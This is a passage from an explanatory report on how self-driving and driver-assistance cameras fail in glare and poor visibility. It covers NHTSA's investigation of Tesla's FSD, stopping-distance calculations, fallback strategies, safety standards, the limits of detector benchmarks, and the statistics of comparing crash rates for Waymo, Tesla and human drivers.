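A better check might require evidence that the road is clear. The software would confirm that the road surface is visible for at least the car's stopping distance, since most obstacles hide the road behind them. A trailer is an exception because the camera can see under it. If the camera is 1.3 m above a level road and the underside of the trailer is 0.9 m above it, the camera can see the road through the gap out to 1.3 / (1.3 − 0.9), or 3.25, times the trailer's distance. For a trailer 68 m away, that is about 220 m. The truck's wheels block part of this view, but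 the middle of the lane could still look open.

Image-quality monitors are therefore much more useful against dirt, fog and general glare than against an object that matches its background. To find the trailer, the car needs a second type of sensor or a visual cue such as the wheels. If it has neither, the carmaker can prevent the system from running on roads where trucks cross.

### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

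Most of the public evidence on how such monitors perform in customers' cars comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury.

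The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, a 71-year-old woman had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Model Y using FSD then hit her at high speed. KQED reported that Arizona police put the crash just after 5 p.m. on November 27. NHTSA gives the date as November 28, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.

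The earlier collisions show that the glare was bad enough to make human drivers crash too. But a monitor of image quality should be able to detect a low sun shining into the lens, though not a trailer that matches the sky. The woman's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms, so there was no trial to reveal what the car's cameras had recorded.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis is a more advanced stage of investigation, after which the agency either closes the case or seeks a recall. This one covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one.

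NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was investigating whether the system reacted appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under this wording, NHTSA could accept that cameras sometimes can't see in glare and still find a defect if the car doesn't detect the problem.

In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed so far, Tesla's system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either detected no problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these crashes, according to NHTSA, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

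If the software detected a vehicle and then lost it, it could have used the lost track as a warning. But a vehicle it never detected had no track to lose, so the monitor has to find the problem in the image itself. NHTSA doesn't report how many of the crashes involved each kind of failure.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection around mid-2021, when it began to drop radar. It started developing an update on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal Arizona crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the crash prompted the update. Tesla later analyzed the nine crashes and judged that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. Affecting a crash could mean only giving an earlier warning.

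### How many crashes were there?

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of Tesla's delayed crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

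NHTSA plans to analyze six more recent incidents that may be related. Two of Tesla's letters show that the agency had also asked for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on 8 in March 2026. The titles of those requests don't indicate how many incidents involved poor visibility or whether the lists overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

Even an exact count wouldn't give a crash rate. MarketBeat, an investor site, reports that in April 2026 Tesla said its customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles on FSD. Nine crashes in that distance would be about one per billion miles, but only a small part of it can have been in glare, fog or dust. Drivers must also have prevented some crashes by taking over. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it didn't ask for a breakdown by visibility.

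### The photon-counting claim

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary of the claim, it "eliminates the degradation" that glare causes in the camera system. Direct photon counting presumably means giving the network raw sensor data, as described earlier.

Using raw sensor data could help in some kinds of glare. If a sensor has 4,096 brightness levels and the image processor turns everything above level 2,000 pure white, a trailer at 2,800 and a sky at 2,400 look identical in the finished picture but are 400 levels apart in the raw data. However, raw data can't restore differences lost when pixels saturate, and it still includes any light scattered by the windshield. It is therefore believable that raw data reduces glare problems, but claiming that it eliminates them is too strong for an ordinary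 sensor.

NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, test results, and the car and software versions that have it. It also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved the system's response, and to say whether it had changed the monitors' thresholds because of photon counting. If engineers believe the cameras can now handle glare, they have a reason to make the monitors less sensitive. If they did, drivers would get fewer warnings, even if the engineers were wrong about the glare.

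Tesla has changed its cameras too, but reports differ on which cars have the new ones. According to Transport Topics, Tesla executives said on a call in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles, which would mean it upgraded cars that customers already own. MarketBeat's account of the same call quotes Elon Musk as saying that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and adds that the filings refer to older vehicles. On that account, Tesla may have fitted better cameras only to new cars, which would not help most of the 3.2 million cars in the investigation.

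### What Tesla has answered

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) opened the correspondence with Tesla in November 2024. Tesla answered in stages, and little of what it wrote is public. In December 2024 it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its reply confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later answer, so no public version of that answer exists.

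NHTSA's July 2026 letter contains 24 requests, including the one for material behind the "Radar Saves Us" document. The most useful request for judging the monitor may be the one about timing. NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asked which conditions the system can't recognize at all. A complete answer would show whether the late alerts came from slow detection or from a decision to wait.

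NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the requests from August 12 to September 23, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the data from each crash. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of Tesla's answers, and no recall or other outcome of the investigation.

The Washington Post sued for Tesla safety records. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), a federal judge let NHTSA withhold the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions, but was not convinced that releasing data on the operational design domain would harm Tesla.

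### How fast a car can go when it cannot see far

Once the software has noticed that visibility is poor, it needs a fallback, and the right one depends on how far the car can still see. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. In this example, the reaction time is 1.5 seconds and the deceleration is 6 m/s², gentler than the hard braking in the earlier examples. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), the car travels 43.6 m during the reaction and 70.4 m while braking, or 114 m in total.

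Solving the same equation for speed gives the fastest the car can go and still stop within a distance d:

v = a × (√(t² + 2d / a) − t)

If the car can't detect an obstacle until it is 50 m away, the highest safe speed is 17.1 m/s, or about 38 mph. The table gives this speed for three reaction times. Half a second is plausible for an automatic system that has to confirm the obstacle first, and 5 seconds is plausible for a driver who was looking at a phone.

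| Distance at which the obstacle is detected | 0.5 s reaction | 1.5 s reaction | 5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 33 mph | 24 mph | 10 mph |
| 50 m | 48 mph | 38 mph | 20 mph |
| 100 m | 71 mph | 60 mph | 35 mph |
| 150 m | 88 mph | 77 mph | 49 mph |

A car's safe speed depends on how far away its system can reliably detect the particular obstacle ahead. In glare, a car might detect most vehicles at 150 m but a white trailer only at 30 m. A speed chosen for most vehicles would then be far too high to stop for the trailer.

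### Warning the driver and handing over

The simplest fallback is to alert the driver. To stop in time from speed v with deceleration a, a driver who reacts in t seconds needs the alert at least t + v / (2a) seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. At 65 mph and with the same braking, that is 3.9 seconds for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, and 7.4 seconds for one who needs 5. If the alert comes 2.5 seconds ahead, the first driver still hits the obstacle at about 50 mph. If it comes one second ahead, neither driver brakes before the crash.

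NHTSA's phrase "immediately before the crash" doesn't specify a number of seconds, but it suggests that some alerts came so late that they would have had almost no value as a fallback, even for a driver with quick reactions.

Drivers who have stopped paying attention can need much longer than 5 seconds to take over. In a simulator experiment published by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in 2017, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who has just looked up must also work out what is wrong, and the glare or dust that affects the cameras may also affect the driver's view.

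A Level 2 car needs to give several seconds of warning even though its driver is supposed to be watching the road, because a system that drives well almost all the time gives people little reason to keep watching. At Williston, for example, the driver went for long periods without hands on the wheel. In its separate analysis of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA counted 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency describes the danger as a disengaged driver meeting a situation that Autopilot cannot detect or respond to. In the FSD case, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to act.

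In 2024, Tesla weakened its "FSD Degraded" alert by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver who is looking away can't see a yellow message but could have heard the chime. There could be a good reason for the change, since frequent chimes annoy people and teach them to ignore alerts. NHTSA asked Tesla for any studies behind the decision, and without them the change is hard to defend.

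What drivers have heard about the system also affects how closely they watch. NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 public statements were accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it works in all conditions. Someone who believed those statements would have little reason to take over in fog.

### Slowing down

A car that slows as soon as visibility falls doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. Slowing also gives the cameras more time to find an obstacle and makes any collision less severe.

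The car should ideally slow down before it enters the fog or dust. Going from 65 to 38 mph at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 6 seconds and about 138 m. If the car begins to slow only when the fog surrounds it, it travels those 138 m too fast for a 50 m view. Sun glare is easier to anticipate. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and place, and a map shows which way the road turns, so a car could slow before a bend that will point its camera at the sun. Dust blowing across a highway is much harder to anticipate.

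Slowing has its own risk when other drivers don't slow too. If a car is doing 38 mph in 65 mph traffic, the vehicles behind are closing on it at 27 mph. Slowing gradually with the hazard lights on lowers this risk, and in thick fog the other drivers should also be slowing.

### Stopping

Stopping keeps a car from running into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. Suppose an automated car stops in a highway lane because of fog, and the same fog keeps a driver approaching from behind at 65 mph from seeing it until they are 50 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver has 6.4 m left for braking and hits the stopped car at 62 mph.

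Stopping in a live lane can be deadly even in clear weather. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, describes a Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 a.m. on October 31, 2025, when a pickup truck hit it from behind and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", which under the reporting order can mean it was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It isn't clear whether the system or the driver stopped the car, or why. Lambert reports a very similar death on a Florida interstate some weeks earlier.

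In November 2022 a Tesla Model S braked abruptly in the far-left lane of the San Francisco Bay Bridge, which led to an eight-vehicle crash that injured nine people. The Intercept (2023) published the surveillance footage. The driver told police that FSD had been on. Neither case appears to involve poor visibility, so they are evidence of what can happen to a stopped car, not of how Tesla's cars respond to glare.

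Stopping on the shoulder or at an exit is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to see well enough to get there. If all its cameras fail at once, it has only its stored view of the scene, and at 65 mph it covers 87 m in three seconds. A driverless car therefore needs enough working sensors to complete the fallback after some fail. A car with only cameras can do this fairly easily if mud covers one of them, but it is much harder if dust blocks them all.

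### Keeping the system within its design conditions

A carmaker can avoid many of these emergencies by limiting where and when the system will switch on. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in safeguards that restrict the systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that makers do this, and it repeated the advice after the Delray Beach crash. Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where the system is suitable to use.

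The NTSB has the better argument, at least for road type. A car can use a map to check, in any light, whether trucks may cross the road ahead. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways, the system would not have been steering at Williston or Delray Beach, so it would not have needed to detect a trailer that matched the sky. The drivers might still have crashed, but they would have had to steer themselves, which makes it harder to stop watching the road.

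Limits on visibility are harder to enforce, because the car must first measure the visibility. If the monitor fails to detect glare, a rule against driving in glare has no effect. The maker can compensate by setting cautious limits based on things the car can determine with certainty, such as the sun's height and direction. These limits would also switch the system off on many bright evenings when it would have worked well, and customers would probably complain. Tesla, by contrast, has publicized FSD with a post saying that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

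### What the standards require

ISO 21448, the standard that covers problems such as glare, came out in full in 2022. It has developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. The aim is to find the unknown hazards and then reduce the risk from the known ones, for example with a better sensor, a narrower operational design domain or a warning. A white trailer crossing in front of a bright sky has been a known hazard since at least 2016. But the standard sets out a process but no acceptable failure rate, so each developer has to decide how often the system may miss such a trailer and justify the figure.

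UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It has applied since 2021, at first only up to 60 km/h, and amendments later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The original version required the car to detect what is ahead at a distance of at least 46 m. This is a sensible figure, since the stopping formula gives 48 m for 60 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver.

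When the system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car, and it should then brake at no more than about 4 m/s². A severe failure can justify an earlier stop. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in those 10 seconds and another 163 m while braking, a total of 524 m, which is much farther than a camera can see in fog. A Level 3 car must therefore be able to drive safely for some time after it notices a problem, and this is a strong reason to give it several types of sensor.

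UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond. The system must also alert the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits, but this doesn't help when it fails to detect the limit, which NHTSA suspects happened in several of the FSD crashes.

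Neither UN regulation applies in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA looks for defects afterward. No federal standard specifies how early a Level 2 system must warn that its cameras can't see.

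## Why benchmark accuracy does not show how reliable a car is on the road

There is no federal standard to test detectors against, so much of the public evidence on how well they work comes from benchmarks, which score a detector on a fixed set of labeled images. A high score means the detector finds most objects in similar images, but it doesn't show how often a car will fail to brake when it should, which also depends on rare conditions, timing and what the rest of the car does.

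### How an average hides a rare failure

In *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions*, Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary color camera with a short-wave infrared camera that filmed the same road scenes. They trained two detectors, YOLOv8x and RF-DETR, on 1,713 pairs of images and tested them on another 800 pairs, 200 each from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. They labeled every object a person could see in either image, so an object visible in only one image counted as a miss for the other camera.

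The color camera matched or outperformed the infrared camera in most of the comparisons. RF-DETR, the stronger detector, found 76% of the objects with the color camera and 73% with infrared, and its mAP was 0.44 with color and 0.37 with infrared. These figures alone would give a carmaker little reason to buy an infrared camera.

The researchers then searched all of the roughly 100,000 pairs for scenes where detection worked better in infrared than in color. They ran several versions of the two detectors on each pair. The software selected a pair if the detectors found something in the infrared image that they missed in the color image, and found nothing in the color image that they missed in the infrared one. The researchers checked the selected pairs by eye, kept 532, and sorted them into four situations. The table gives the share of objects that RF-DETR found in each situation.

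| Selected scenes | Color camera | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Glare on the windshield | 33% | 72% |
| Water droplets on the windshield | 65% | 80% |
| Distant vehicles | 73% | 79% |
| Objects with low contrast | 76% | 81% |

The researchers chose these scenes because infrared did better in them, so the figures show that the failure exists but not how common it is. The 532 pairs don't give a frequency either, because the software's results were inconclusive for 61.5% of the collection and the researchers left out near-duplicates. A search for scenes that favor the color camera would also have found many. Under the strictest sorting rule, before any check by eye, the software classified 3,649 pairs as favoring the color camera and 1,668 as favoring infrared.

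A failure this large may barely change the overall score. Suppose 1 in 200 test images has glare this bad. If the detector finds 33% of the objects in those images and 76.3% in the rest, it finds 76.1% overall, a difference too small to stand out when comparing detectors. A random sample of 200 images would also have a 37% chance of containing no such glare.

The low-contrast result looks mild partly because it is also an average. Recall counts every object in a scene, including those in plain view. If a scene contains ten obvious cars and one motorcyclist who blends into the background, a detector that misses only the motorcyclist still has a recall of 91%. For people in the low-contrast scenes, average precision was only 0.14 with the color camera, versus 0.30 with infrared.

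### Testing detectors in bad conditions

Researchers have long tried to expose such weaknesses by deliberately degrading test images. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs that software had degraded in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five strengths. Later that year, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the same changes to object detection benchmarks, including one of German street scenes. Detectors scored only about 30% to 60% as high on the degraded images as on the originals.

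Those benchmarks made it hard to claim that a good score on clean images was enough. But their main score is an average over all 15 kinds of damage, so a detector that failed completely on reduced-contrast images would lose only about a fifteenth of its score. The software also reduced contrast evenly across each image, so the benchmarks didn't test for a local loss of contrast.

Newer tests use photographs of real bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The table shows each detector's mAP on clear days and how much of it the detector lost in each condition.

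| Detector | Clear-day mAP | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

All five detectors lost at least half of their score at night. The fog scores are harder to trust because the clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones only about 4. Detectors usually do better in uncrowded scenes, so the emptier roads may have offset any loss caused by fog. A fairer test would compare the same streets in both conditions.

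YOLO11m lost 91% of its average precision for trucks at night, but the night images contain only 22 trucks, of which it found five. With so few, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. It found 59% of trucks on clear days, so its recall almost certainly fell at night, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The study's researchers rank detectors by the share of their clear-day score that they keep in bad conditions. This measure is easy to misread because it favors detectors that were worse to begin with. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 80%, ahead of YOLO11m with 75%, but YOLO11m still had the higher average mAP in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45.

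The researchers also measured calibration. For YOLOv8n, the average gap between the confidence scores and the share of correct boxes was 1.6 percentage points on clear days and 1.4 at night, although its mAP had fallen by more than half. Objects with no box don't count toward this gap, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss most of the objects on the road.

Neither glare nor a bright sky was among the test conditions, so these results say little about a white trailer on a sunny afternoon.

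### What the score leaves out

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one. Suppose there are four vehicles on a road. Detector A finds three with no false boxes but misses the fourth, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 0.75. Detector B finds all four, but ranks three false boxes above the third vehicle and another between the third and fourth. Its precision at the four correct boxes is 1, 1, 3/6 and 4/8, so its average precision is also 0.75. If the fourth vehicle is a trailer across the lane, B is much safer, provided its threshold is low enough to keep that box.

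Average precision also depends only on the order of the scores. If haze cut every score in half, the order and the average precision would stay the same. But a car with a threshold of 0.25 would lose every box that used to score between 0.25 and 0.5. Taylor and colleagues found that a detector with a threshold set on clear days misses far more at night, and lower scores are one way this can happen.

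The score also counts every miss equally, although most errors that Kaul and colleagues examined would not have required hard braking or steering. It doesn't reflect when a miss happens either. Suppose an object comes into view 40 m away and the detector misses it for a quarter of the approach. Recall is 75% whether the gap falls between 40 and 30 m or between 30 and 20 m. A car at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop, so it still has room to stop after the earlier gap, but the later gap could cause a crash.

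*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a test based on this stopping distance. In a driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors examined the camera image. A run passed if the detectors' average confidence score reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign and stayed at or above that level. The researchers tested 972 combinations of weather, sun position and objects that partly hid the sign, then 1,056 more, many of them harsher.

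The detectors passed comfortably in clear weather when nothing blocked the sign. When a parked ambulance hid part of it, their average was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only at 13.55 m. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, their average rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then recovered. A planner that had begun to brake for the sign might have stopped braking during the drop.

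One run combined a low sun straight ahead with a sign whose contrast, texture and color the researchers had altered. The average was 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82 at 19.55 m and fell back to 0.40 at 16.55 m. The researchers attribute this to the combination of the altered sign and severe glare. But the same sign under a high sun gave nearly the same results, 0.40 at the stopping distance and 0.42 at 16.55 m, so the altered sign was probably the main cause. The simulator's sun was also set 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into a lens, so the run is poor evidence about glare.

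The researchers repeated the test twice with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, then recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 m. At 25 mph, the average was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 m. All five detectors missed the sign, so agreement between detectors does not always mean that they are correct.

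These results don't predict how often a real car would run a stop sign. The five detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than driving images, no carmaker is known to average them in this way, and 0.75 is a strict requirement. The tests also covered only one kind of object. Still, checking whether a detection comes early enough and lasts measures what a driver needs much better than counting correct boxes does.

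Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure how often the driver catches what the detector misses. Suppose a trailer blocks a car's lane once every 100,000 miles, and the system misses 1 in 100 such trailers for the whole approach. An attentive driver who catches 99 of every 100 misses would crash once per billion miles, while a distracted driver who catches only half would crash once per 20 million miles. The crash rate differs by a factor of 50, even though the detector and its benchmark score are the same.

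### What a run without failures proves

Testing the whole car avoids many of these problems, but then the number of tests becomes the limit. Suppose a car fails in a share p of trials, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

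For large n, the solution is very nearly

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A car that brakes correctly in 10,000 trials out of 10,000 could therefore still fail 3 times in 10,000. One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, and two raise it to about 6.3 / n.

The trials have to be independent, and video frames are not. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames last less than six minutes. If they show ten different trucks, they are closer to ten trials than to 10,000, and ten faultless trials still allow a failure rate of 26%. (The shortcut gives 30%, since it is less accurate for small numbers.)

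The rule is a strong reason to test known hazards deliberately. To show that its car misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 white trailers under a bright sky, a carmaker needs 3,000 approaches without a miss. That takes 250 hours on a test track, at five minutes per approach. If cars on public roads meet such a trailer once every 10,000 miles, collecting the same evidence there takes 30 million miles of driving. But the track tests would need many trailers, backgrounds and sun positions, because 3,000 approaches to one trailer on one afternoon would be nearly the same trial repeated.

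### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because human drivers cause so few per mile. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* reports an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. By the 3 / n rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than that.

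The required distance depends somewhat on who counts the deaths and over what period. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit group, puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. At that rate, the required distance falls to about 268 million miles. The council counts deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts them only up to 30 days. The rate also varies with the season. NHTSA's rate was 1.05 for the first half of 2025 but 1.10 for the full year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

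The best-known version of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from RAND, a US research institute. It uses the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and repeats the calculation for reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
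|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if nothing goes wrong on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is based on the random error in a count, which is typically the square root of the count. A fleet would have to record (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths before the 95% margin of error shrinks to 20%. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles. The third row is calculated for a car that really is 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

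Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 518 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and should add simulations and tests of specific scenarios. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about a month and a half. But those cars would already be carrying passengers, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately before many of them are on the road.

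After a software update, miles driven with the old version are evidence of the new version's reliability only if the update made nothing worse. If an update improves most driving but makes the detector more likely to miss one kind of trailer, that flaw could take a very long time to show up in the crash rate.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough miles for us to answer some of these questions. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo put the difference at 841 crashes (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together, these figures imply that the robotaxis were in about 185 injury crashes, while Waymo expected about 1,026 from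 human drivers.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. A count of 185 has a 95% margin of error of about 27, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The choice of human baseline affects the result more. Waymo's figures work out to about 68 injury crashes per 100 million miles, not far below the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for all US driving. Using that national rate as the baseline would be unfair to Waymo, because city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways and human drivers leave many minor injuries unreported. Much of the 82% reduction therefore depends on adjusting for these differences correctly.

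An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), Waymo did less well in Austin.

Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above NHTSA's latest figure for human drivers. One death would raise that upper limit to about 1.8. Researchers would also have to decide which deaths to count. For example, in January 2025 a person died in San Francisco when a speeding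 car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of which was an empty Waymo.

A low crash rate also doesn't rule out other serious failures. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

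*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. The company's crash record therefore comes largely from slower roads, and it can't show how the same cars would handle a trailer crossing a rural highway if they were travelling at 74 mph.

### Tesla's record

The public has many reports of Tesla crashes but little information about each one. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the federal data list 236 crashes in July 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance, more than in any earlier month. Four of them were fatal. The count alone can't show that the system became more dangerous, because customers may also have driven more miles with it.

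Comparing Tesla with other carmakers is also hard. Companies only have to report the crashes they know about, and a Tesla usually sends crash data to the company automatically. A carmaker whose cars don't do this may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so its reported count can be too low.

The details that would identify a camera failure are often missing from public crash records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn from them. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, found that Tesla had blacked out the reasons its cars stopped in live lanes, where other vehicles hit them.

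The crash count is also a poor guide to how often the detector fails. If a driver sees the truck and brakes in time, no crash report records the miss. Drivers who distrust the system may switch it off when the sun is low, which removes some of the hardest miles from the record. The count also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the cameras, such as when another driver runs a red light.

### How people do in bright sun

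Human drivers also crash more in bright sunlight, so a camera system doesn't have to be perfect in the sun to match them. A study published by Donald Redelmeier and Sheharyar Raza in 2017 covered 6,962 patients whom a Toronto hospital had treated over two decades after life-threatening crashes. They compared the weather at the place and hour of each crash with the weather there at the same hour one week earlier and one week later. The risk of a crash was 16% higher in bright sunlight, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 24%.

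Comparing the same hour on the same day of the week is a good way to remove the effects of rush hour and weekend habits. But people may drive more on sunny days, so the risk per mile may have risen by less than 16%. Redelmeier and Raza suggested that bright light creates an illusion that makes drivers underestimate their speed. Their result covers bright sun from any direction, including afternoons like the one at Williston, when the sun was behind the car. It doesn't measure how much worse people do with a low sun in their eyes.

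### Why a fleet's crash rate cannot isolate camera failures

Suppose glare affects 1% of a robotaxi fleet's miles, and human drivers crash at the same rate in glare as elsewhere. About 10 of the 1,026 injury crashes that Waymo's figures imply for human drivers would then happen in glare. If the robotaxis had 18 of their 185 crashes in glare, they would crash 82% less often than people overall but about 80% more often in glare. Their total would also be 185 if they had two crashes in glare and 183 elsewhere.

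Waymo's record in glare may be excellent, but its overall crash rate can't show whether it is. A company could fairly easily calculate the sun's position for every crash and every mile, and publish a separate crash rate for driving toward a low sun, without revealing how its software works.

A crash rate would still measure the whole car, not just its cameras. If lidar found every vehicle that Waymo's cameras missed, the cameras could fail every sunny evening without causing any more crashes. Waymo could measure these camera failures by counting how often the cameras miss a vehicle in the lane that lidar or radar tracks. Tesla can't make that comparison in most of its cars, so people would have to review recorded video or drive test cars with extra sensors to find out what the cameras missed.
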